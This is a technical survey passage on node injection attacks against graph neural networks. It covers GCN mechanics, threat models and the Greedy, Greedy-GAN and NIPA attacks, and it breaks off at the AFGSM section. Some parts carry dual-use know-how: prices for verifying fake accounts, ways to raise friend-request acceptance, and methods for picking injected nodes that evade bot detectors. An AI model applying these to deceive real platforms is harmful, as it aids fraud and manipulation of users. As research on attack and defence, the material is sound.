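# Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks

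## Graph neural networks and the effect of an added node

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another or accounts that follow one another. To classify a node (one paper or account), a GNN combines the node's own features with those of the nodes linked to it. The links usually carry useful information, which improves the predictions. However, an attacker who cannot alter a node may still be able to influence its classification by linking a new node to it.

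In a node injection attack, the attacker adds nodes to a graph and chooses their features and links, but leaves the existing nodes and edges unchanged. The attacker tries to make the GNN misclassify existing nodes. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) gives the example of an adversary who opens new accounts and connects them to existing users to sway a decision system. In a citation network, the injected nodes would be fake papers. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2018.

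### Graphs, features and labels

Two matrices describe a graph with $N$ nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ is $N \times N$, with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ holds one node's numerical features. Each node also has a class label, but most of the labels are missing. Node classification is the task of predicting the missing labels from $A$, $X$ and the known labels.

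Four datasets recur in this literature. Cora is a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, and each paper's features record which of 1,433 words it contains. Citeseer is a similar network of 3,327 papers in six classes. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) built the Reddit dataset in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* from 232,965 forum posts of September 2014. Two posts are linked if the same user commented on both, and each post's label is the community where it appeared. The ogbn-arxiv dataset, from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), contains 169,343 computer science papers in 40 subject areas, with the older papers for training and the newest for testing.

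Cora and Citeseer are very small. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), Zheng, Zou and colleagues complained that most attacks and defences had been run only on graphs of fewer than 10,000 nodes, far smaller than those in real applications. Larger graphs have since come into use, but Lan and Yuan still ran their July 2026 experiments on Cora, Citeseer and two other citation networks. The small graphs are also sparse. A paper has four links on average in Cora and fewer than three in Citeseer, compared with almost fourteen in ogbn-arxiv.

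### One layer of a graph convolutional network

The standard GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. It remains one of the most widely used, generally with two layers, according to Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*. One layer computes

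$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with a self-link added from each node to itself, so that a node's own features count along with its neighbours'. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's degree, which is its number of links, including the self-link. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, a softmax turns each node's numbers into class probabilities.

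The formula is easier to read for a single node $v$. Writing $\tilde d$ for a node's degree including the self-link, the layer gives

$$h_v' = \sigma\left(\sum_{u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}\; h_u W\right),$$

where $u$ runs over $v$ and its neighbours. So the layer is a weighted sum, and a neighbour's weight falls as its own degree rises. A paper that cites three others has more influence on each of them than a survey that cites three hundred. Hamilton and colleagues also describe a simpler variant that takes the plain average over the node and its neighbours, in which every neighbour counts the same.

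After one layer, a node's representation depends on its direct neighbours, and after two layers, it also depends on the neighbours' neighbours. In a two-layer GCN, an injected node can therefore influence a target two links away. Averaging over neighbours improves accuracy because linked nodes tend to have similar features or the same label, a property called homophily.

### A worked example

In this example, a model averages the features of a node and its neighbours, as in the simpler variant. It outputs class A if the first coordinate of the average exceeds the second, and class B otherwise. The target node has features (1, 0.2), and its two neighbours both have features (1, 0.4).

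The predicted class depends only on the sign of the difference between the coordinates. Dividing by the number of nodes does not change that sign, so it is enough to add up the differences. The target contributes 0.8 and each of its two neighbours contributes 0.6, for a sum of 2.0, so the model outputs class A. The attacker then links a new node with features (−2, 2) to the target, leaving the target's own features and its two existing links unchanged. The new node's difference is −4, which lowers the sum to −2.0 and changes the output to class B.

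If the target has twenty such neighbours, its differences sum to 0.8 + 20 × 0.6 = 12.8. Three injected nodes of the same kind reduce the sum to 0.8, so the target stays in class A, and a fourth makes the sum negative. Well-connected nodes are therefore harder to attack, but most nodes in a graph like Citeseer have few neighbours.

The GCN's degree weighting can limit how many targets one injected node flips. Suppose that the target's two neighbours have no other links, and keep the same decision rule. If the injected node links to this target alone, its weight is $1/\sqrt{2 \times 4} \approx 0.35$, more than the 0.25 that the target's own features receive, and the output flips as before. If the attacker links the node to a hundred such targets, its weight on each falls to about 0.05 and none of them flips. The break-even point is nine targets. Under the plain average, the injected node's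 weight on each target does not depend on how many targets it links to, so it could flip all hundred.

All of this depends on how extreme the attacker is allowed to make the features. With no limit, one injected node, for instance at (−7, 7), would have been enough for the well-connected target too. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) describe this using the breakdown point from robust statistics, which is the smallest share of an estimator's inputs that an adversary must control to move the result arbitrarily far. For a mean, that share tends to zero as the number of inputs grows, because a single bad input is enough. They studied false links between existing nodes and acknowledged that the effect of such links is not really unbounded, because a false neighbour brings only the features it already has. An injected node comes much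 closer to the unbounded case because the attacker chooses all its features.

Their remedy was an aggregation function that gives little weight to inputs far from the rest, and whose error stays bounded as long as the attacker controls less than half of the inputs. But the plain sum and average are still widely used. *PEANUT* (2026), which presents an injection attack, finds that models that rely more heavily on neighbourhood aggregation are more vulnerable to injected nodes.

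### Kinds of attack

The main alternative to injection is a graph modification attack, or edge-editing attack, in which the attacker adds or removes links between existing nodes or alters their features, without changing the set of nodes. For feature edits on a simplified GCN, Mafi and colleagues derive that the most damaging perturbation grows with the square root of a node's degree, so the attacker should focus mainly on well-connected nodes, from which the damage spreads. An injection attacker cannot alter existing nodes and has to add new ones to spread the damage.

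Attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input graph after the model has been trained, and the model's parameters stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the victim trains on it. Zheng and colleagues regard evasion of a secretly deployed model as the most common real-world case. They add the condition that the nodes to be classified were absent during training, which they call the inductive setting, as when a platform classifies new users.

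In their review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) call an attack targeted if it aims at particular nodes and untargeted if it aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set. Lan and Yuan instead use "untargeted" to mean that any wrong class will do, even though they attack one chosen node at a time.

Definitions differ most on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can use its gradients to find the most damaging features. This is rarely realistic, but it shows the worst case. Zheng and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which states that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

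In a black-box attack the attacker lacks the model's design and parameters, and beyond that papers disagree:

- Jin and colleagues allow a black-box attacker to query the model but withhold the training labels. An attacker who has the labels but not the parameters is in their terms a gray-box one.
- Zheng and colleagues allow both the training labels and a limited number of queries.
- Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, grant the graph and the training labels, and their attack does without queries.
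- Lan and Yuan allow queries that return the model's prediction scores, and withhold the victim's training data.
- *PEANUT* assumes access to node embeddings, the model's internal representations of nodes, which most of the others would not call black-box at all.

Two success rates for "black-box" attacks may therefore describe attackers with quite different resources.

An attacker without access to the target model often trains a surrogate model. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to design the injected nodes, then adds them to the real graph, hoping the damage transfers to the target. Many surrogates drop the non-linear function $\sigma$ from the GCN, so that $L$ layers collapse into the single product $\hat A^L X W$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $W$ is the product of all the weight matrices. The two-coordinate example is such a model, with one layer, plain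 averaging and a $W$ that subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Transfer can fail because, as Lan and Yuan point out, the surrogate and target may have different boundaries between classes. They therefore optimise directly on the target's outputs.

### The formal statement

Suppose the attacker injects $m$ nodes into a graph of $N$ nodes. The new graph has the matrices

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & V \\ V^{\top} & B \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_I \end{bmatrix}.$$

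The top left block is the old adjacency matrix, unchanged. The $N \times m$ block $V$ records the links between old and injected nodes, and $B$ records those among the injected nodes. Some attacks leave $B$ empty, as Lan and Yuan do for stealth. The matrix $X_I$ holds the injected nodes' features and is placed below the old features. In the worked example, $V$ is a column with a 1 for the target and a 0 for each of its neighbours, $B$ is a single 0, and $X_I$ is the row (−2, 2).

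The attacker chooses $V$, $B$ and $X_I$ so as to minimise the number of correct predictions on a set $T$ of target nodes. With $f_\theta$ for the model, $G' = (A', X')$ for the enlarged graph and $y_i$ for the correct label of node $i$, the problem as Zou and colleagues set it out is

$$\min_{V,\,B,\,X_I}\; \bigl|\{\, i \in T : f_\theta(G')_i = y_i \,\}\bigr|.$$

In an evasion attack $\theta$ is fixed, whereas in a poisoning attack it results from training on $G'$. The poisoning attacker therefore has to predict how changing the graph will change the trained $\theta$, which is a harder problem with one optimisation nested inside another.

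This objective counts correct predictions, so it changes in whole-number steps and has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore replace it with a smooth loss, typically the training loss with its sign reversed. They also usually don't know the true labels $y_i$, so Zou and colleagues substitute the surrogate's predictions, and Lan and Yuan substitute the target model's prediction before the attack.

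The budget limits the number of injected nodes $m$, the number of links each may have, and the range of their feature values. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, set that range from the smallest to the largest value anywhere in the original features. This is meant to keep the injected nodes from standing out, since a defender could otherwise delete every node with impossible values.

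Their rule weakens the attack considerably in the worked example. The original features run from 0.2 to 1, so the strongest node the attacker may inject is (0.2, 1), with a difference of −0.8 instead of the unrestricted node's −4. Flipping the target with two neighbours now takes three injected nodes. Flipping the target with twenty takes sixteen, which bring its sum to exactly zero, so the first coordinate no longer exceeds the second.

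Attack budgets vary widely. Zou and colleagues (2021) allowed 500 injected nodes with up to 100 links each. On ogbn-arxiv, 500 nodes are 0.3% of the graph, but their 50,000 links are enough to reach each of the 48,603 test papers once. Lan and Yuan (2026) allow one injected node with one link for each target. Their node features are mostly yes-or-no entries for words, so they also cap how many of these the attacker may switch on.

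### A model that never reads the graph

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is an ordinary neural network that predicts a node's class from that node's features, without using $A$. An injection attack leaves the first $N$ rows of $X'$ identical to $X$, so a trained MLP gives every original node the same class as before, however many nodes the attacker adds and however extreme their features. Zou and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, models that use the links lack this protection.

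The protection holds at test time, but in a poisoning attack any injected nodes that enter the training set with labels become training examples like the rest. It also doesn't help against an edge-editing attacker who is allowed to rewrite the target's features. Finally, it requires each node's features to belong to that node alone. *Open Graph Benchmark* includes a protein network with no node features, so it averages the features of each node's incoming links and feeds those to the MLP, which therefore depends on the graph for that dataset.

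Before any attack, graph-free models such as MLPs are less accurate than models that use the links, as the table shows. The figures for Cora and Citeseer come from Kipf and Welling (2016), those for Reddit from Hamilton and colleagues (2017), and those for ogbn-arxiv from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020). The graph-free model for Reddit is logistic regression, which is simpler than an MLP.

| Dataset | Measure | Features only | Features and links |
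|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | accuracy | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Citeseer | accuracy | 46.5% | 70.3% |
| Reddit | F1 score | 0.585 | 0.930 to 0.954 |
| ogbn-arxiv | accuracy | 55.5% | 71.7% |

On Cora and Citeseer, the models trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, and scarce labels probably favour a model that can use information from neighbouring papers. But the gap is still 16 points on ogbn-arxiv, which has some 91,000 training papers. It is smaller on Pubmed, another citation network, where Kipf and Welling found 71.4% accuracy without the links and 79.0% with them.

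These figures make the MLP a natural baseline for judging attacks. If an attack pushes a GNN's accuracy on ogbn-arxiv below about 55%, an MLP that ignores the links would have been more accurate.

Later work has narrowed the accuracy gap between MLPs and GNNs. *OrthoReg* (2023) uses the graph to guide the training of an MLP that afterwards needs only node features, and reports accuracy on ogbn-arxiv close to but still below that of GNNs. Such a model should keep the MLP's immunity to evasion, but poisoning could still affect it because the graph is used in training.

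Immunity may also be the wrong goal, because a node's correct class can change if enough of its links change, and a model that keeps its old prediction is then wrong. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) calls this over-robustness and measures it with an edge-editing attack. In the setting where links mattered most, over-robustness was 26.5% for the MLP and 13.5% for the GCN. This objection applies less to injection, because a fake account that follows a real user does not change who the user is. However, genuine new neighbours do carry information, and the matrices do not show which ones are genuine.

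A compromise is to run both kinds of model together. *Less is More* (2025) pairs a GCN with an MLP that processes the features without using the links. On Cora, the pair does worse than competing methods when there is no attack, but better as the share of edited links rises towards 25%. The attack edited links and did not inject nodes.

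## Why adding nodes is considered more realistic than editing edges

Researchers first studied injection because it seemed to require less access than edge editing. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* that earlier attacks changed the links or features of existing nodes. They considered this almost impossible on a social network, where an attacker would have to hack into the server or log in to other people's accounts. To inject nodes, the attacker only has to register accounts and link them to existing users.

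*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to edit links on a network like Facebook: breaking into members' accounts, breaking into the database, or manipulating members into adding or deleting links themselves. The paper argues that this is hard to do without being caught. However, in its example of injection, the attacker creates fake profiles and then manipulates real members into linking to them, so injection can depend on manipulation too.

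The same reasoning applies to citations. To change a published paper's references, an attacker needs its authors' cooperation or access to the index that stores the references, but posting a new paper requires neither. Wang, Cheng and colleagues argued from social networks but ran their experiments on the citation networks Cora and Citeseer. An important difference between social and citation networks is who has to agree to a link.

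### The price of a fake account

Fake accounts are cheap. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge publicised an index of what sellers charge to pass the text-message check on a new account. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives average prices of $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and $0.11 for LinkedIn. At the price for X, verifying 500 accounts, one for each injected node that Zou and colleagues allowed, would cost about $50. Prices are higher in Japan and Australia, partly because of photo ID rules.

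Fake accounts are harder to keep than to open. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) reports that Facebook disabled over 2.2 billion of them in the first quarter of 2019, most within minutes of creation. But the fakes that survived and formed connections made up roughly 5% of monthly active users that year.

Keeping fake accounts from being blocked also takes some effort. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011), in *The Socialbot Network*, ran 102 fake accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. The accounts posted status updates and at first befriended one another. Facebook blocked only 20 of them, after users had flagged them as spam. In a pilot where the accounts did neither, it blocked 14 of 15.

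### Friend requests need consent

On Facebook, a friendship exists only if both sides agree, so the attacker can propose entries of $V$, but other users decide which become 1. Most injection attacks omit this constraint and let the attacker choose any links within the budget.

Several field studies have measured how often people accept requests from fake accounts. Boshmaf and colleagues first sent requests to random users and then to friends of the users who had accepted. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, examined 1,000 fake accounts that other people had created on Renren, then China's largest social network. *The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks* (2016) includes a test on the business network Xing.

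| Study | Who received the requests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Boshmaf and colleagues, Facebook | 5,053 random users | 19.3% |
| Boshmaf and colleagues, Facebook | 3,517 friends of friends | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, Renren | users chosen by existing fake accounts | 26% |
| *The Security of Organizations and Individuals*, Xing | 101 random users with over 400 friends | 67.3% |
| *The Security of Organizations and Individuals*, Xing | 71 members of one organisation | 14.1% |

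For comparison, Renren users accepted 79% of the requests that real accounts sent. These rates are at least ten years old, and both users and platforms may have become more careful since.

An attacker can get some links, but not necessarily the ones the attack algorithm selects. On Xing, a fake account targeting ten particular people in an organisation befriended two of them. Sending more requests from other fake accounts may not help much, because someone who refuses one stranger will probably refuse the next. Having mutual friends helps more. On Facebook, the acceptance rate rose to as much as 80% as the number of mutual friends grew.

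The Facebook and Renren studies both found that popular users are more willing to accept strangers. But the model's predictions for these users are also the hardest to flip, because the users have so many real neighbours.

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has an easier task, because the fake accounts can connect to any users who accept their requests. Breuer and colleagues describe how an attacker can find such users by sacrificing some fake accounts to learn who accepts, then sending requests from the remaining fakes only to those people. To test an injection attack under this constraint, researchers could first sample the set of users who would accept, then let the attacker optimise over that set alone.

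### Follows and citations only go one way

Following an account on X requires no consent, and neither does citing a paper. In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023) use such follows to attack models that detect Twitter bots. The attacker already runs a bot and, to get it classified as human, adds one new account with one link, which is always a follow. The new account has no followers, so the attacker doesn't have to buy any. The attack succeeded between 74% and 96% of the time against four GNN detectors on two datasets of Twitter accounts. The researchers trained these detectors themselves, so the result does not show that the attack would have worked on Twitter's own system.

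A new follower or citation can change a node's class because many GNNs, including the GCN as researchers usually apply it, treat every link as two-way. A fake paper that cites a real one becomes its neighbour, just as if the real paper had cited the fake. There is little reason to let these links change a node's class, since people can't control who follows them or cites their papers.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Trust in Directed Graphs*, studied models that take link direction into account. In the 2026 version of their paper, the attacker cannot change the target's outgoing links, since that would require the target's account, but can change links between other existing nodes. On the citation network Cora-ML, the accuracy of an ordinary GCN on the targets fell from 89.5% to 12.0% when the attacker could change as many links as the target had. A version that reads only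 outgoing links kept its accuracy of 86.5% under attacks designed for the ordinary GCN, but fell to 10.5% when the attack was designed for it specifically.

The attacker had gone around the restriction by changing the outgoing links of the nodes that the target links to. This is edge editing, and in practice it would require control of those neighbours' accounts. An attacker who can only inject nodes does not have this option. Suppose that the rows of the adjacency matrix stand for the node that makes a link and the columns for the node that receives it. If no real node links to an injected one, the enlarged matrix is

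$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & 0 \\ C & B \end{bmatrix},$$

where $C$ holds the links from injected nodes to real ones. Each layer of the outgoing-only model averages over the nodes that a node links to. For a real node, these are all real, so its representation after one layer is the same as before the attack. The same argument applies to the second layer and to every later one. Thus, once training is over, injected nodes cannot change such a model's predictions for real nodes, just as they cannot change an MLP's.

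This immunity fails if a real user follows a fake account back, or if a real paper cites a fake one. The first seems much more likely. Ignoring incoming links also lowered accuracy on Cora-ML by three percentage points when there was no attack, because those links carry useful information too.

Hou and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise that uses both directions but gives more weight to outgoing links. Against attacks designed for it, a GCN with this change kept 75.0% accuracy on Cora-ML, slightly above the 73.5% of an MLP. On Citeseer it kept only 20.5%, far below the MLP's 49.0%. The weighting also considerably reduced the damage from an existing injection attack.

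### What the attacker has to know

Most attacks also assume that the attacker can see the graph. Zheng and colleagues, for example, give the attacker all the nodes and links and every label outside the test set. This is reasonable for citations, which are largely public, but less so for Facebook, which hides its social graph. Boshmaf and colleagues note, however, that an attacker can reconstruct parts of that graph by crawling from profile to profile.

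An attacker may need to see only part of the graph. Wang, Nie and colleagues trained their attack on a portion of a Twitter dataset containing about 50,000 of its million accounts, then used it on bots in four other portions. The success rates stayed within about one percentage point of those on the original portion. *Cluster Attack* (2021) also limits an injection attacker to the features and links of the nodes it has observed.

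Features may be a bigger obstacle than links. An attacker can write a profile or an abstract, but may not know how the platform selects and processes features from them. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020) tests this by giving injected nodes random features sampled from the original graph and optimising only the links, which made the attack significantly weaker. Even an attacker who knows the processing may choose features that no real text could produce.

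Like injection attacks, edge-editing attacks usually assume a visible graph, so this assumption doesn't make edge editing more realistic by comparison. Injection can be easier to carry out than edge editing and still be difficult.

### Editing without breaking in

The access argument's other claim, that editing existing nodes is nearly impossible, is too strong. Seven years before Wang, Cheng and colleagues made this argument, Boshmaf and colleagues described Koobface, a botnet that took over social network accounts and used them to spread malicious links. But stealing accounts at scale required infecting many computers first, and attackers who take whatever accounts are available will rarely get the ones whose links they need to change.

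An attacker can sometimes change edges without stealing any accounts. *From Bi-Level to One-Level* (2022) considers an analyst who builds a graph from the answers to queries. An attacker who tampers with those answers can add or delete edges. *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (2017) targets a system that groups domain names by which machines look them up. Malware on an infected machine can add nodes and edges to that graph by looking up more names. This system is not a GNN, but the example shows that what an attacker can change depends heavily on where the graph's data comes from.

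Attackers can also edit the links of accounts they own. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) models this by assigning a cost to each edge. The cost is low for a link between two of the attacker's fraudulent accounts and higher for a link to a normal user, whose account the attacker must first compromise. In the Twitter attack, the target is the attacker's own bot, so the attacker could presumably have changed whom it follows instead of registering a second account. Similarly, researchers can change the references in their own preprints by posting revised versions.

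Access depends on whether the attacker controls a node, not on whether the node is new. For example, changing the profile of a year-old fake account counts as a graph modification attack because the account is an existing node, but the change requires no more access than creating another fake account.

### An attacker with a few existing accounts

In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) reason that a real attacker has a few bot accounts, none of them prominent, and cannot take over a celebrity's account. They therefore limit their attacker to altering the features of 1% of the existing nodes, which is 27 papers on Cora, and exclude the best-connected nodes. The attacker also sees neither the model's parameters nor its predictions.

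The attacker has to decide which nodes to alter, and can do so from the graph alone. Imagine a random walk that at each step moves to a random neighbour or stays where it is, with equal probability for each option. With $M$ for the matrix of these probabilities, node $i$ receives the score

$$I_i = \sum_{j} \left[M^{L}\right]_{ji}.$$

The score of node $i$ is the expected number of random walks at that node after $L$ steps, if one walk starts at every node. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a GCN with plain averaging and under some assumptions about the labels and the network, the expected first-order increase in the loss from altering a node is proportional to its score.

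However, taking the nodes with the highest scores did not work very well. It raised the loss, but the number of misclassified nodes soon stopped growing because nearby nodes tend to affect the same targets. The final method therefore skips the neighbours of each node it has picked and stops counting targets that an earlier pick already influences strongly. The table gives accuracy when the attacker cannot pick the best-connected 10% of nodes. JK-Net is a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers. It had seven layers here, compared with two in the GCN.

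| Dataset and model | No attack | Random 1% altered | Chosen 1% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 85.6% | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| Cora, JK-Net | 86.2% | 68.8% | 52.7% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 75.1% | 71.3% | 65.1% |
| Citeseer, JK-Net | 72.9% | 60.8% | 46.6% |
| Pubmed, GCN | 85.7% | 82.0% | 77.3% |
| Pubmed, JK-Net | 85.8% | 75.9% | 62.1% |

The damage to the GCN is moderate, and on Cora, picking the allowed nodes with the most links did just as well. The damage to JK-Net is far greater, probably because its seven layers carry an altered feature much further than the GCN's two.

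The experiment gives the attacker some help. The attacker sees the whole graph, and Ma and colleagues used the model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which features to alter and in which direction. They argue that a real attacker would know which changes to make from experience with the subject, which is plausible for spam but harder to judge elsewhere. Still, the attacker doesn't need anyone to accept a new link, since the accounts already have their links.

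### Access, damage and visibility

The claim that injecting nodes needs less access than editing edges does not imply that injection does more damage or is harder to notice, though the three claims are easily confused. Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that injection can do more damage under certain conditions, while several detectors have easily identified injected nodes.

Judged only by the access it requires, node injection is clearly more realistic than editing strangers' links. Its advantage is greatest for follows and citations, provided the model treats them as two-way, and smaller for friendships, which require the other person's consent. Injection has no obvious advantage over an attack like that of Ma and colleagues, which alters only accounts the attacker already controls.

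## The first fake-node attacks, 2018 to 2020

Three attacks from 2018 to 2020, Greedy, NIPA and AFGSM, showed that fake accounts can change how a model classifies the accounts around them, at least when the model is an ordinary GCN without defences.

The attacks differ mainly in how they search for good links and features. The search is hard because a link or a word is either present or absent, so the attacker can't make the tiny adjustments that work on images. The attacker also can't try every combination, since a single injected node with ten links has more than $10^{27}$ possible sets of neighbours in Cora.

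### Greedy: one link and one feature at a time

Wang, Eaton and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes*, described what they believed was the first attack of this kind on GCNs. The paper is an early version of *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*. Their Greedy attack tries to raise the objective

$$J = \sum_{i}\Bigl(\max_{c} f_{i,c} - f_{i,y_i}\Bigr),$$

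where $f_{i,c}$ is the model's score for class $c$ at node $i$ before the softmax, and $y_i$ is the correct class. A node's term is zero if the model classifies it correctly. Otherwise, it is the lead of the winning class over the correct one. The attack then works as follows:

1. Calculate the derivative of $J$ with respect to every possible link and feature of the injected nodes, as if these zeros and ones could vary continuously.
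2. Add the missing link with the largest derivative.
3. Switch on the missing feature with the largest derivative.
4. Repeat until the links and features reach the budget.

This is faster than trying each link, but a derivative only describes the effect of a tiny change, and the attacker has to change a link from 0 to 1. The link with the largest derivative may not be the best one, and Greedy never removes a link it has added.

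In this objective, a correctly classified node's term is zero and has no gradient, so only nodes that are already misclassified influence the choice of links. Correctly classified nodes change as a side effect. AFGSM avoids this by comparing the correct class with the highest-scoring other class, which provides a gradient from the start.

### How much damage Greedy did

The first experiments injected many fake nodes, equal to 20% of the number of real ones. Greedy lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81% to 16%, but random fake nodes lowered it to 29%, so most of the damage came from the quantity of fake data.

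In the revised paper, Wang and colleagues ran a narrower test with 100 random targets. They injected fake nodes equal to 2.5% of the graph's original node count, with about ten links each. On Cora, that is about 68 nodes and 680 links, or almost seven links per target. Accuracy on the targets fell from about 80% to below 10% on both Cora and Citeseer.

An attacker can also inject fewer nodes and give each one more links. On Citeseer, injecting 1% fake nodes lowered accuracy to 14% when each had ten links and to 6% when each had 25.

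Well-connected targets were harder to flip, as one would expect from averaging over neighbours. Among the 100 targets, accuracy on those with at most five links fell from 78% to 4%, while it did not fall at all on those with more than twenty. But judging by the reported fractions, there was only one such target, so this says little about well-connected nodes in general. The earlier experiment on the whole of Cora is more informative:

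| Links of the node | No attack | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 82% | 13% |
| 6 to 10 | 85% | 25% |
| 11 to 20 | 87% | 37% |
| more than 20 | 75% | 50% |

Here the best-connected nodes did lose accuracy, though much less than the others.

### Greedy-GAN: adding a discriminator

Greedy may give an injected node a strange mixture of features. To prevent this, Greedy-GAN adds a discriminator, a small neural network that learns to tell injected nodes from real ones by their features. The attack alternates between making 10,000 changes to the injected nodes and training the discriminator for ten rounds. A weight $c$ sets the importance of fooling the discriminator relative to damaging the GCN. Unlike Greedy, Greedy-GAN can also remove links and features.

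In the first experiments on Cora, Greedy-GAN lowered accuracy to 34%, so it did less damage than the random nodes. It did better in the revised paper, where, with 5% injected nodes and 10,000 links, accuracy on Cora fell to 25% under Greedy-GAN, 15% under Greedy and 42% under random injection. This budget is also extreme, since the original Cora graph has only about 5,400 links.

The weight $c$ made little difference over most of its range. A GCN's accuracy on Cora stayed between 4% and 8% for values of $c$ from 0.001 to 10, and rose to 33% only at 1,000.

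Greedy-GAN made the fake nodes' features harder to recognise. On Cora, a separate discriminator reached an F1 score of 0.75 on Greedy's nodes and 0.46 on Greedy-GAN's. But Wang and colleagues had trained it on random fake nodes, and a defender with examples from the attack itself would probably do better. The discriminator also doesn't use links, so it would not flag an injected node with ordinary features and seventy links.

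### NIPA: poisoning as a sequence of decisions

The Greedy attack picks each link for its immediate effect, while the Node Injection Poisoning Attack (NIPA) is designed to account for later steps as well. NIPA alters the graph before the model trains on it. Sun and colleagues first described it in 2019. The conference paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Node Injections* by Sun, Wang and colleagues, followed in 2020.

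NIPA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The state $s$ consists of the current graph and the labels of the injected nodes. Each action has three parts:

1. Choose an injected node.
2. Choose another node, real or injected, and link the two.
3. Choose a class label for the injected node.

The attack ends when it has used up its links. With 28 injected nodes in Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers in seven classes, choosing all three parts at once would mean comparing over 550,000 combinations. Sun and colleagues instead use a separate neural network for each part, so a single step involves fewer than 3,000 options. The second and third networks receive the injected node chosen by the first. The third does not receive the new neighbour, so NIPA chooses the label without directly considering the link it has just added.

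Each of these is a Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of an option. For the best possible sequence of actions, the true values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the state after action $a$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.9. A reward ten steps later therefore counts for about a third of an immediate one. During training, NIPA simulates many attacks, sometimes acts at random to explore, and adjusts the networks to bring the two sides of the equation closer together.

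To calculate the reward, the attacker trains a surrogate GCN on the poisoned graph. The reward is +1 if the surrogate misclassifies more of the labelled nodes than before the action, and −1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues chose this rule because accuracy barely changes from one link to the next, which would make the raw change an unstable signal. However, a link that causes ten errors earns the same reward as one that causes a single error, and a link that has no immediate effect but helps later links cause errors earns −1.

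### What NIPA achieved

Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on all the unlabelled nodes, which made up 80% of each graph. On average, the injected nodes had as many links as the real ones.

| Dataset | No attack | Random, 1% injected | NIPA, 1% injected | Random, 10% injected | NIPA, 10% injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 85.4% | 84.0% | 79.0% | 75.6% | 69.8% |
| Citeseer | 77.3% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 62.0% |
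| Pubmed | 85.6% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 77.0% | 69.0% |

At an injection rate of 1%, NIPA did several times as much damage as random injection. At 10%, random injection did more than half as much damage as NIPA on Cora-ML and Pubmed. NIPA was more effective when Sun and colleagues gave the injected nodes more links or first removed some of the graph's real links.

The attack relies on the strong assumption that the victim will train on labels the attacker supplies. Sun and colleagues give the example of a payment platform that predicts how risky its users are, but a fraudster who opens an account there doesn't get to choose its risk label. The assumption is more plausible where people choose the labels themselves, such as when an author picks a subject area for a paper.

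Choosing the labels well doesn't seem to matter much. A version of NIPA with random labels on the injected nodes did only one to two percentage points less damage on Cora-ML, which is within the variation between runs. Labels made Greedy less effective. Wang and colleagues found that it cut accuracy on Cora to 8% when none of the injected nodes had labels, but only to 23% when a fifth of them did.

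NIPA gives each injected node the average features of the graph plus random noise, without optimising them. Sun and colleagues say this keeps the injected nodes similar to real ones, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the features are zeros and ones, as in Cora, noise of this size is much larger than the average, and the injected nodes would look nothing like real nodes.

Sun and colleagues also compared the poisoned graphs with the originals and found similar overall statistics when they injected few nodes. In Cora-ML, for example, the number of triangles rose from 1,558 to 1,566 with 1% injected nodes. These graph-wide statistics can't show whether an individual injected node stands out.

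### AFGSM: a formula instead of a search

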